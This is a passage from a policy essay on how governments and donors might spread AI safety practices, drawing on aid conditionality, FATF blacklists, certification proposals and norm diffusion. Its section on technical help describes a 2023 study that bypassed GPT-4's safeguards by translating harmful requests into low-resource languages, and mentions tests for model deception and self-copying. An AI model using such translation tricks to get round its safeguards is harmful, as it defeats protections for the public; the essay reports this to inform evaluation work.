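Donors don't hand out aid at random. They may send more to countries where democracy is failing, which makes aid look harmful, or to countries that are already improving, which makes it look useful. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, got round this problem by using the EU's calendar:

1. The presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, passes to a different member state every six months, in an order that governments agree well in advance. The state that holds it from July to December chairs the meetings on the next year's budget.
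2. When a former colonial power held the presidency in those months, its former colonies on average received more EU aid the following year.
3. The rotation has nothing to do with whether a particular country was about to hold fairer elections. Carnegie and Marinov therefore used only the part of each country's aid that the rotation predicted, and looked at rights and democracy over the next four years.
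4. Both improved, but the gains faded after the extra aid ended.

Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, repeated the analysis with the same data and confirmed the extra aid, estimating it at about 16%. A country's former colonies received no extra aid when it held the presidency from January to June. The Council does not settle the budget in those months, so a sound design should find no effect then.

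The benefits were less certain. Iannantuoni added a second human rights index, which adjusts for monitors becoming stricter over the years, and also tried predicting aid from which countries the presidency holder favoured in its own aid budget. The table shows the estimated change in each score when EU aid grows by a factor of about 2.7.

| Outcome | Predicting aid from colonial ties | Predicting aid from the holder's own priorities |
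|---|---|---|
| First rights index (0 to 14) | +2.08, significant | +1.08, significant |
| Democracy score (−10 to 10) | +2.38, not significant | +0.17, not significant |
| Second rights index | +0.08, not significant | −0.08, not significant |

A 16% increase in aid would therefore raise the first rights index by about 0.3 points out of 14. The democracy estimate based on colonial ties is no smaller, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Iannantuoni also calculated the margins of error differently from Carnegie and Marinov, which may explain why the democracy result is no longer statistically significant.

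It is also unclear which countries the result applies to. When Iannantuoni looked at each presidency separately, former colonies received clearly more aid than other countries only during the two French presidencies, and that difference disappeared after adjusting for income, trade and similar factors. Of 109 former colonies, 49 tended to receive less aid when their former ruler held the presidency. Iannantuoni marked the paper as preliminary and incomplete, and it does not appear to have been published in a journal since, so it is more a reason to doubt the result than a refutation.

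Carnegie and Marinov think the gains came from the conditions attached to the extra aid. If they are right, their experiment provides little evidence about paying for capacity, but it does provide evidence that conditions can work for as long as the money lasts.

### Programmes that are easy to count

Assistance can also lose its purpose while funding continues. *Confront or Conform* (Bush 2013) describes how American democracy programmes became less likely to confront autocratic governments and more concerned with measurable outputs. Bush attributes this partly to growing competition and professionalism among the organisations that run the programmes. These organisations need grants to survive, and they are more likely to get them for projects that the host government tolerates and whose outputs the donor can count. Bush's later book supports the argument with three decades of project records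 and case studies of Jordan and Tunisia.

Critics doubt that "measurable" and "tame" match so closely. In a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) published, Richard Youngs pointed out that a donor could count the protests it had supported, though supporting protests would hardly be tame. Another reviewer, Garber, objected that Bush treats election programmes as a challenge to the host government, although many governments now welcome them.

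For AI, Youngs's point means that a promoter can keep using metrics if it chooses better ones. Almost any government will accept a workshop on responsible AI, and the organiser can report how many officials attended. Governments are much less likely to welcome a grant to an evaluator who may announce that the country's leading model helps people make weapons. Instead of attendance, the promoter could count the serious flaws that evaluators found and the developer then fixed.

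### What happened when American money stopped

In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid, and by July USAID had stopped running programmes. The US had been allocating more than $2 billion a year to democracy assistance, according to *Democracy Assistance* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) estimates that the government cancelled 1,677 grants for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding, worth about $14 billion. That was 69% of all such grants and 97% of USAID's. The estimate relies on lists that officials sent to Congress in March 2025 and later revised.

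International IDEA and IFES, two organisations in the field, surveyed 151 and 125 groups respectively that spring. In the International IDEA survey, 47% had relied on the United States for at least half their budget, compared with 24% in the IFES survey. The International IDEA survey included American-style contractors, nearly all of them heavily dependent on US money, while the IFES survey covered mostly national and local groups. Around four in ten of the affected groups in each survey lost about half their budget or more. Only 5% of those in the IFES survey said new money was mostly making up for the loss.

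These figures may overstate the damage, since groups in trouble had more reason to reply and the survey organisers depend on the same donors. But *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance* (Sabet and Abbott, 2026), which surveyed 177 media outlets and support organisations in 41 countries, also found large losses. The typical American grantee lost between 35% and 40% of its annual revenue, and its staff fell from 16 to 10. About 30 organisations without American support had a smaller change, which was not statistically significant. Sabet and Abbott both used to work for USAID, and they think its media programmes were generally effective.

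Many outlets thought they had spread their risk by taking grants from USAID, different State Department offices and separate non-profit organisations, but all of that money came from the US government, and all of it stopped. Few other donors stepped in. Nearly half the respondents said support from other international donors had also fallen in 2025, while 22% said it had risen.

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which made $286 million in grants in 2024, fared better. The administration withheld its money too, but NED is a private foundation that Congress funds directly, and in August 2025 a court ordered the government to stop withholding the money. A funder with its own legal claim to its budget is safer to rely on than a programme inside a ministry, though NED still depends on Congress for funding each year.

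Sabet and Abbott also found that in many countries the loss of American diplomatic support did more harm than the loss of money. El Salvador, for example, quickly passed a law on "foreign agents". Most outlets survived by cutting pay, staff and coverage. The surveys measure what happened to organisations, so they cannot show whether any country became less democratic as a result, and in many places the pressure on independent media had been growing for years.

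Donors had also interrupted programmes before 2025. GAO studied El Salvador, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia, where American agencies stopped helping some government bodies after reports of antidemocratic actions and moved the money to private groups. None of the 12 grants GAO examined had a plan for this, and the programmes lost momentum. An AI safety institute is usually a government body too, so a promoter that funds one should decide beforehand what it will do if the government uses the institute to examine its critics' software.

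### Technical help for AI testing

Paying for an institute would cost far less than the benefits in most of the bargains so far. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year, roughly three times what USAID spent on democracy in an average country. The 50,000 chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country cost about $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. A promoter could fund an institute of Canada's size for decades with a small fraction of that.

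Computing time is also affordable on this scale. In 2025 India's government was offering researchers and start-ups advanced chips at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour. At that price, 100 chips would cost around 57 million rupees, or $650,000, to run for a year. The programme is domestic, but it gives an idea of what a foreign donor would have to pay. A donor could also lend time on its own data centres. This would avoid exporting chips, but the donor could then cut the researchers off as easily as Washington cut off Fable 5.

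Some help costs almost nothing to give another country. Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 for anyone to use. A new institute can use it instead of writing its own, but its staff still have to know which dangers to test for and how to tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was run badly.

The network of government institutes has tried to build that knowledge through joint testing. In an exercise that Singapore led and published in June 2025, institutes and other public bodies tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. Kenya, the only African founding member of the network, took part. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker on average in other languages than in English. The testers also found they could not leave the marking entirely to another AI model, because it sometimes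 disagreed with human reviewers.

Tests in local languages can also help the promoter's own citizens. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they bypassed GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Anyone with translation software could have done the same. The smaller gap in the 2025 exercise may mean that developers have since improved their safeguards, but the two studies used different models and methods.

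This makes language testing one of the easier kinds of help to offer. The target gets models that work better for its own people, and the promoter learns about weaknesses it might not find alone. But most existing development money for AI has other aims. The £80 million AI for Development programme, which Britain, Canada and others announced in 2023, mainly supports AI skills and applications in Africa. Better language data could also help evaluators, but building a farming chatbot does not teach people how to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

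Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that poorer countries should treat safety as part of development. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes safety standards in its help with nuclear technology. Their best example of a local benefit is cybersecurity. A 2022 attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. They also say that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, which cannot be right because $4.12 billion is well under 1% of Africa's GDP. The article is a commentary and does not test whether safety assistance has these benefits.

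Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted weapons may have asked for more help, so the help may not have been the cause. Still, training AI evaluators could carry a similar risk, because they learn to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, and some of those skills would be useful to an attacker. A promoter could begin with language tests and ordinary security checks, and share its methods for testing whether models can help make biological weapons only with governments it trusts.

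These AI programmes have produced more evidence about models than about the effects of assistance. The joint exercise showed how two models behaved, but it did not show whether the Kenyan team tested better afterwards or whether a developer changed anything. The figures for institute funding and computing time cover government spending, and a foreign donor could not tell from them what its money would achieve. Democracy assistance took more than a decade to produce data that Finkel and colleagues could analyse, and AI assistance has had much less time.

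A promoter could learn more quickly whether training works by planning to measure it from the start. If a course has more qualified applicants than places, the promoter could choose among them by lottery. A few months later, it could give both groups the same hidden-flaw test that it might use to check an institute. Comparing their results would measure the training's effect on skill at little extra cost.

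Training an institute's staff cannot give it the authority to test a closed model before release. Assistance is therefore better suited to countries that mainly use models built elsewhere than to a government that is protecting its own developers and may have all the money and expertise it needs.

Where assistance does fit, the collapse of American aid suggests that an institute should trace each grant back to the government or foundation that ultimately provides the money, because grants from the same source can all end at once. The host government could pay a rising share of the costs from the start, which would also show whether it wants the institute. If the government refuses to pay even a tenth of the salaries in the third year, the promoter should expect testing to stop when the promoter's funding ends.

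## Public lists and certification: pressure through markets and reputation

A promoter can also publish a list of countries that fall short of a standard, without having to pay those countries or get their agreement. The list puts pressure on a country if banks, investors and other governments treat it differently as a result, or if its own government fears that they will.

The best-known lists of this kind come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Several proposals for AI borrow from it. Researchers agree that governments take its lists seriously but disagree about why.

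### How FATF lists a country

FATF began in 1989 as a small group of governments looking for ways to stop drug traffickers using banks. It now has about 40 members, and most other countries have accepted its standards through regional partner bodies. Its process has five steps:

1. FATF publishes its standards, the 40 Recommendations. Governments must, for example, make terrorist financing a crime and require banks to identify their customers.
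2. About once a decade, experts from other governments and international organisations evaluate each country. They study its laws, visit to see whether officials apply them, and discuss a draft report with the government.
3. FATF's members decide whether the weaknesses are serious enough to list the country. Governments that promise to fix them go on the "grey list". The "black list" is for the most serious cases.
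4. A grey-listed government agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress.
5. Once FATF judges the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms have begun and are likely to last. If they pass, FATF removes the country.

Côte d'Ivoire took two years to complete the last two steps. It agreed to a plan in October 2024, then improved its checks on who really owns companies and prosecuted more cases. FATF removed it from the grey list on 30 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the list the same day.

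FATF's June grey list had 22 countries and territories (FATF, 2026). FATF has removed Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026), which leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Ghosh and Strohecker report that FATF also warned Vietnam about its slow progress. All of Vietnam's deadlines had passed by May 2025.

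The black list consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments, for example, to make their banks end relationships with North Korean banks and to check transactions involving Myanmar more carefully. It asks for much less when a country is on the grey list. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a notice from Finland's financial regulator, explains that FATF doesn't require extra checks on these countries and that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. Members need only consider FATF's findings when they assess risks.

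If a grey-listed country loses money, it is therefore mostly because banks and investors do more than FATF asked. But regulators do encourage banks to pay attention to the list. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American banks to consider FATF's position on the listed countries, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

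### Whether banks avoid listed countries

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks enforce the lists without being ordered to, because the lists give them information about risk. Banks move money away from listed countries, which makes it more expensive for governments to ignore the standards, so governments change their laws.

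Morse tested this with data for 2010 to 2015. Listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted ones, and the difference was larger in countries with more cross-border banking, which had more to lose. Morse also found that a country's cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt, were about 15% lower when it was listed than when it was not.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) repeated this last test in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*. Morse had data on 47 listed countries, but the statistical model dropped every observation that lacked a figure for any control variable, such as inflation or public debt, which left only ten of them.

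| Test | Listed countries | Observations | Bank liabilities while listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, with controls | 10 | 656 | 15% lower, significant |
| Same observations, no controls | 10 | 656 | 14% lower, significant |
| All available observations, no controls | 47 | 2,680 | 3% lower, not significant |

Taking out the controls hardly changed the result for the ten countries, so the effect seems to have disappeared because Case-Ruchala and Nance added 37 more. This isn't conclusive, since controls that made little difference in the ten countries might have mattered in the others. But with all 47 countries, the margin of error allows an average fall of at most about 6%.

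Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no significant effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds. This result is much less informative because its margin of error runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 17%. Later tests on foreign direct investment and World Bank aid found no correlation with listing either.

Other researchers have found losses. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found in 2016 that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer international payments, although they sent as many as before. But the United Arab Emirates attracted record foreign investment in 2023, when it was on the grey list all year. Listing probably does substantial economic harm to some countries, but there is no reliable evidence that it does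 so to most.

Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who screen customers for banks, and their answers suggest why the effect might be small. Banks consult many lists, including those of the US Treasury, the EU and the UN. They also buy detailed information about individual customers and their associates, which is far more useful than knowing that a customer's country has weak laws. Banks include FATF's list in their screening because regulators expect them to, but they may give it little weight.

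### Fear of being listed

Governments may change their laws because they expect to lose money, whether or not they would. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were essential because they created fear of financial harm. When asked for an example of such harm, the official replied, "It's simply believed."

Suppose a government would lose 30 by reforming and expects to lose 40 if it is listed, when it would actually lose only 5. It will reform, and if it does so in time to stay off the list, it will never find out that it overestimated the harm from being listed.

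Jason Sharman's *The Bark Is the Bite* (2009) emphasises reputation. As Case-Ruchala and Nance summarise it, a list marks a country as a bad actor, and local businesses that depend on the country's good name then press their government to reform. If those businesses serve well-known foreign clients, the clients may leave before FATF has listed any country. An earlier article by Sharman on developing countries describes the spread of anti-money-laundering laws as an exercise of power, in which rich states used blacklists to coerce poorer ones that had little need for the rules.

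Despite the title of their paper, Case-Ruchala and Nance agree with the other researchers that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster, and that countries with more cross-border banking reacted more strongly. They all also think that fear of losing business influences governments, but they disagree about whether the business actually leaves.

A new list of countries with poor AI regulation would not start with FATF's reputation. If a few governments ignored it and nothing happened to them, others would soon stop worrying about it.

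### Laws, enforcement and crime

The evidence that FATF's lists lead countries to change their laws is fairly strong. Thailand, for example, moved to a more serious list in February 2012, passed new laws on terrorist financing and money laundering about a year later, and came off the lists in June 2013. But FATF lists countries partly because they lack such laws, and the action plan they then receive includes passing them. Listed countries also get deadlines and expert advice, so the public list may not be the only cause of the changes.

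It is less clear that the lists improve enforcement. FATF's first blacklist, begun in 2000, eventually covered about two dozen countries and territories. FATF had removed them all by 2006, although Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the results as a mixture of compliance, partial compliance and continued non-compliance. The current process is stricter because FATF now assesses whether a country's system works in practice, and many action plans require more investigations and prosecutions. Faking these is harder than passing a law and not enforcing it, although a government can raise the numbers by prosecuting easy cases.

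In the best test of everyday enforcement, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed about 3,700 firms, across 182 countries, that set up companies for clients. FATF's standards require such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure from blacklists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This suggests that pressure can change conduct as well as laws, though tax havens also depend more on this business and have more reason to protect its reputation.

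There is hardly any good evidence about crime itself, because criminals don't report how much money they launder. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A large effect on crime therefore seems unlikely, though the rules might still deter some people. Uganda left the grey list in 2024 after four years, and its score for perceived corruption has not improved since. Corruption is a different crime from money laundering, but corrupt officials usually need somewhere to hide their money.

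### Who gets hurt

Banks sometimes respond to rules against money laundering by dropping whole groups of customers, which bankers call de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of most of the money-transfer companies it served, including one that many Somali families in Britain relied on to send money to relatives. Somalia had almost no ordinary banks that could replace them. Somalia was not on FATF's lists, so the lists did not cause the closures. Banks feared fines, and these customers brought in too little profit to justify the risk.

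A country can also get stuck on the grey list after doing what FATF asked. In June 2014, FATF decided that Syria and Yemen had completed their action plans on paper. Both were still on the list twelve years later because it had been too dangerous for FATF to send a team to either country to check.

The standards can also give governments an excuse to control their critics. FATF requires countries to prevent terrorists from raising money through charities, and in November 2024 Venezuela passed a restrictive law on non-profit organisations. FATF has told Venezuela to consider changing the law. An AI standard on misuse could give a government a similar excuse to monitor people who use AI models.

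### Grades for fighting human trafficking

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that grades countries on their efforts against human trafficking. The best go in Tier 1 and the worst in Tier 3, and countries at risk of falling to Tier 3 go on a watch list. Tier 3 countries can lose some American aid, though presidents often waive the penalty.

In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the trafficking report covered them, and also when they were on its watch list. They explain this mainly by social pressure. Ministers dislike seeing their country graded below its neighbours, and journalists and campaigners can use a simple grade more easily than a long report. The possible loss of aid may also have mattered, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. Kelley and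 Simmons later edited *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, which includes Morse's FATF study and a section by sceptics.

The trafficking report also shows how a rater can undermine its own ratings. In 2015 the State Department moved Malaysia up from Tier 3 while the United States was negotiating a trade agreement with it. A new American law would have made the agreement much harder to conclude if Malaysia had stayed in Tier 3. Reuters reported that the department's trafficking experts disagreed with its diplomats about 17 countries that year and prevailed on only three. As with the Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard, favouring friendly governments weakens the incentive to reform.

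### Proposals to certify countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate rules on AI and the ability to enforce them. In one version, its regulator would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

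Member states would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Governments usually hesitate to punish one another because each would prefer somebody else to bear the cost. The organisation could therefore make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that any government that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of one large market could start a collapse of the system.

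Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency checks how well each government supervises its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses governments against the agency's standards. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, so Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023 after changing its aviation law.

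Restricting imports would be much harder for AI, because inspectors can't see which model helped design a car or write its software. AI Singapore's language model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, so if China were uncertified, a strict rule would also exclude products that used the Singaporean model, even if Singapore had a certificate.

The proposal in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies on access to chips alone. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield compares this "Secure Chips Agreement" with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. The agreement would start with a registry to track chips from factory to data centre, and only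 six companies would report to it at first. Later steps would add audits and perhaps features built into the chips that confirm their location.

Newer chips quickly make older ones uncompetitive, so countries could not easily stockpile chips and then abandon the rules. Belfield also argues that the agreement would offer China more than existing controls do, because China could regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. In the decision rule, this would raise China's chance of being rewarded for compliance (q1) above zero.

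But Belfield expects attempts at smuggling, and resentment in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they lost access. The proposal also assumes that bipartisan support in Washington will keep export controls in place. The controls have lasted, but their terms have changed too often for a certificate to ensure reliable access to chips.

### Who would act on an AI list

Banks pay attention to lists of risky countries partly because mistakes can be expensive. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money. A company that buys an AI model from a badly regulated country risks no comparable penalty.

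Insurers are probably the closest equivalent to banks here, since they lose money if a client's AI system causes damage. But an insurer would want to know about the particular model and how the client uses it. A national rating would be even less useful to it than FATF's list is to a bank, because companies in the same country can differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's grades for American companies alone ranged from C+ to F.

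An AI list would therefore probably need governments to enforce it, as both proposals intend. That would make certification a form of conditionality, with an international body deciding who has complied. A separate body could still help, because its inspectors might be better at spotting compliance that exists only on paper, and a target might accept its decisions more readily than Washington's. But certification would not make the chips more valuable to the target, or stop a president from withholding them anyway.

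### What countries would have to meet

FATF wrote its 40 Recommendations a decade before it published its first blacklist. In its early years, its members could not even agree to publish a "white list" of countries with good systems. AI has no equivalent of the Recommendations yet. The signatories of the November 2026 Paris declaration have only promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, and evaluators still disagree about what many test results mean.

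Trager and colleagues say that certification should wait until governments agree on minimum standards. A body that started earlier would mostly reward compliance on paper, unless it began with a narrower standard for data centres. Inspectors can check whether an operator has counted its chips and identified its customers, even without agreement on how to measure a model's danger. These checks would not show that anyone had tested the models.

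### Who would rate the United States and China

FATF has never put the United States or China on its lists. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. One bad mark is not enough for a listing, so the United States' absence from the lists doesn't prove favouritism. Congress later passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite work by Gutterman and Roberge suggesting that the lists depend less on evidence than on the interests of FATF's most powerful members.

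An AI body would find this problem harder to avoid than FATF did. FATF could list small financial centres and still affect much of the business it cared about. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a body that certified everyone except developers in those two countries would leave out most frontier models.

The United States would also have trouble qualifying. Trager and colleagues' version requires countries to license large training runs, which US federal law does not do. Foreign governments could not easily press the United States to change this by withholding chips, since American companies design most of them. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, partly over espionage concerns. China would then have little reason to accept the agency's judgements.

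FATF has evaluated China, which joined in 2007. The IMF, to which China already belonged, led the evaluation, and FATF adopted the report in 2019. China also had a vote on the standards. But the evaluators studied banks and police work, which are less sensitive than the inner workings of a country's best AI models. For AI, each side might accept evaluators from a neutral organisation if they checked only how its regulator worked and left the models to domestic testers. Each government would still have to trust the tests that the other ran on its own companies.

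## Persuasion and local adaptation: how norms spread without a bargain

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Within fifteen months Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and China had announced something similar. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them did it to get aid or chips.

Norms can spread without a bargain through persuasion, imitation or local adaptation. In persuasion, a promoter argues, praises or criticises but offers nothing in return for adoption. In imitation, a government copies a rule because its peers have one, whether or not anyone asked it to. In local adaptation, people inside a country rework a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs, institutions and priorities. All three processes can contribute to a single institute.

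Imitation may be more common than promoters think. In *The Diffusion of Regionalism*, Risse concludes that regional organisations have spread mainly because governments copied one another, and less because a promoter pushed them. But imitation can easily end in isomorphic mimicry, since a government that copies an institute to look respectable has little reason to do more than set it up.

If the promoter offers nothing, the left-hand side of the decision rule is zero, so the target adopts the promoted rule only if C is negative, meaning that the rule's domestic benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Persuasion tries to change what officials think the rule is worth, while local adaptation changes what the rule requires.

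### How Southeast Asia accepted one foreign idea and rejected another

In *How Ideas Spread*, the best-known account of local adaptation, Acharya (2004) argues that local people adopt a foreign norm when they can graft it onto their existing beliefs and prune the parts that do not fit. This is easier if respected insiders lead the adaptation and if the norm raises the standing of existing institutions. Early Southeast Asian rulers, for example, borrowed Hindu ideas about kingship that increased their authority, and kept their older beliefs about a ruler's spiritual power.

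Towards the end of the Cold War, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed a security organisation for Asia and the Pacific, modelled on one in Europe. The idea behind it was "common security": rivals should reduce danger together through openness and arms control instead of deterring one another. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was wary. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later said, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia". ASEAN's members preferred informal talks, whereas the European model included binding obligations, intrusive verification and a link between security and human rights.

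A network of Southeast Asian think tanks with good access to ministers helped rework the proposal. The new version, "cooperative security", still included all the major powers and still rejected deterrence, but it left out the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. It gave ASEAN a leading role, which made the idea much more attractive to ASEAN's members. The ASEAN Regional Forum, whose measures for building trust were voluntary, held its first meeting in 1994, with China, Russia, Japan and the United States taking part.

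Four years later, after the Asian financial crisis, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed "flexible engagement", which would let ASEAN members comment on one another's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours. This challenged ASEAN's rule against interference, which most members still valued. The think tanks were divided, and other ministers saw Pitsuwan as promoting a Western agenda. ASEAN set up an informal review of members' economies and a crisis team that was told to stay out of their internal affairs.

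American power does not explain these results, because Washington at first opposed cooperative security, which succeeded, and was closer to flexible engagement, which failed. Regime survival is a better rival explanation. Flexible engagement could have embarrassed authoritarian governments, and cooperative security no longer carried that risk once its human rights element had been dropped. Acharya replies that the rule against interference already served to protect such governments, and that Thailand and the Philippines accepted ASEAN's decision even though they had wanted change. This defence is reasonable, but if the rule protected these governments, their belief in it is hard to separate from their self-interest, and two cases are too few to show which mattered more.

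Either explanation would lead someone promoting AI safety standards to drop the demands that threaten governments most. But ASEAN dropped binding obligations and verification, which a promoter needs in order to tell whether an evaluation regime works.

### Persuasion compared with the offer of membership

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, studied a case where persuasion was harder. In the 1990s the EU, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) wanted Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania to treat their ethnic minorities better. Sometimes they used only visits, letters, praise and criticism. At other times the EU or the Council of Europe also made membership depend on changing a particular law.

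Kelley divided the record into 64 cases by issue and government, and judged whether each resulting law was compatible with international standards. The organisations stayed out of 20 cases. They used persuasion alone in 25, and only two of those (8%) ended with a fully compatible law. In the other 19 they added a membership condition, and almost three-quarters of those ended with a fully compatible law.

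The gap was widest where domestic opposition was strong. In Kelley's statistical model, the chance of a compatible law in such cases is 3% with persuasion alone and 57% when a membership condition is added.

Latvia shows how quickly a condition could work. After independence, about 700,000 of its residents, mostly Russian speakers, had no Latvian citizenship. In June 1994 parliament passed a citizenship law with strict quotas on how many could apply, although the Council of Europe had warned that this would keep Latvia from joining. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back, and in July parliament replaced the quotas with a timetable that the European organisations had helped to design. These organisations then spent several years trying to persuade Latvia to fix the law's remaining problems, but they failed until the EU made fixing the main ones a condition of membership.

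The Council of Europe rewarded Romania with membership too early. It admitted the country in 1993 and called on it to pass a law on minorities, in line with Romania's commitments. Romania never passed one, despite years of visits and criticism.

The organisations never used conditions without persuasion, so the comparison cannot show how well conditions would have worked alone. Years of argument may also have helped bring about laws that Kelley credits to conditions. But several governments changed their position just before an EU decision on their application, and politicians often said openly that membership was the reason. The study also measures mainly laws, so it provides little evidence of how officials treated minorities afterwards.

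### Where there is no membership to offer

Nobody can offer Brazil or Malaysia anything like EU membership in return for an AI testing law. We therefore can't use Kelley's 57% to estimate what offering chips or model access would achieve, especially since Schimmelfennig and Scholtz found that the EU's weaker offers had no consistent effect.

The 3% figure may be too pessimistic for AI. It applies to governments facing strong opposition, often from nationalist parties or from voters who did not want to share citizenship. Most countries have no comparable movement against testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and many ministers have probably not formed an opinion. A few of Kelley's cases were more like this. Persuasion alone helped to improve Romania's education law and Latvia's labour law, and when officials in the Baltic states were fairly open to easier citizenship tests, the work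 was mostly discussion, training and technical changes.

Persuasion alone will probably fail in countries with frontier developers, because a rule that delays releases has powerful opponents there. But persuasion can make another offer more likely to succeed. The earlier target, for example, would gain 25 from complying at a cost of 30. If a promoter convinces its officials that testing would save local banks 10 in fraud, the cost falls to 20 and the target accepts.

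Persuasion can also affect a rule's content. In Kelley's cases, the prospect of membership gave governments the reason to act, while OSCE diplomats often helped shape the solutions. AI researchers who have spent years talking to a country's regulators are likely to have the same influence if its government decides to legislate.

### Chinese companies and their commitments

China is the most important test of whether frontier safety practices spread without a bargain, because the promoters of those practices have mainly tried to influence it by denying it chips. Only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments at first, and the Carnegie Endowment called the absence of the others a substantial limitation.

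In December 2024, Chinese firms including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research. China Daily reports 17 signatories, compared with the three Chinese companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments. Much of the list would be familiar to a Western developer, but it appears to have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control.

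The companies' record on these promises is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in late 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek had stayed out of a second domestic round. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with xAI and Mistral. By October there were signs that companies were changing their conduct. The Concordia AI newsletter reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that the developer of Kimi had moved to curb offensive cyber use.

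The most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for monitoring and managing these risks, along with test results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026. The dangers tested include cyberattacks, deception and a model's ability to copy itself, so the laboratory is studying the risks that the Seoul text was written to address. Its framework does not bind any other developer.

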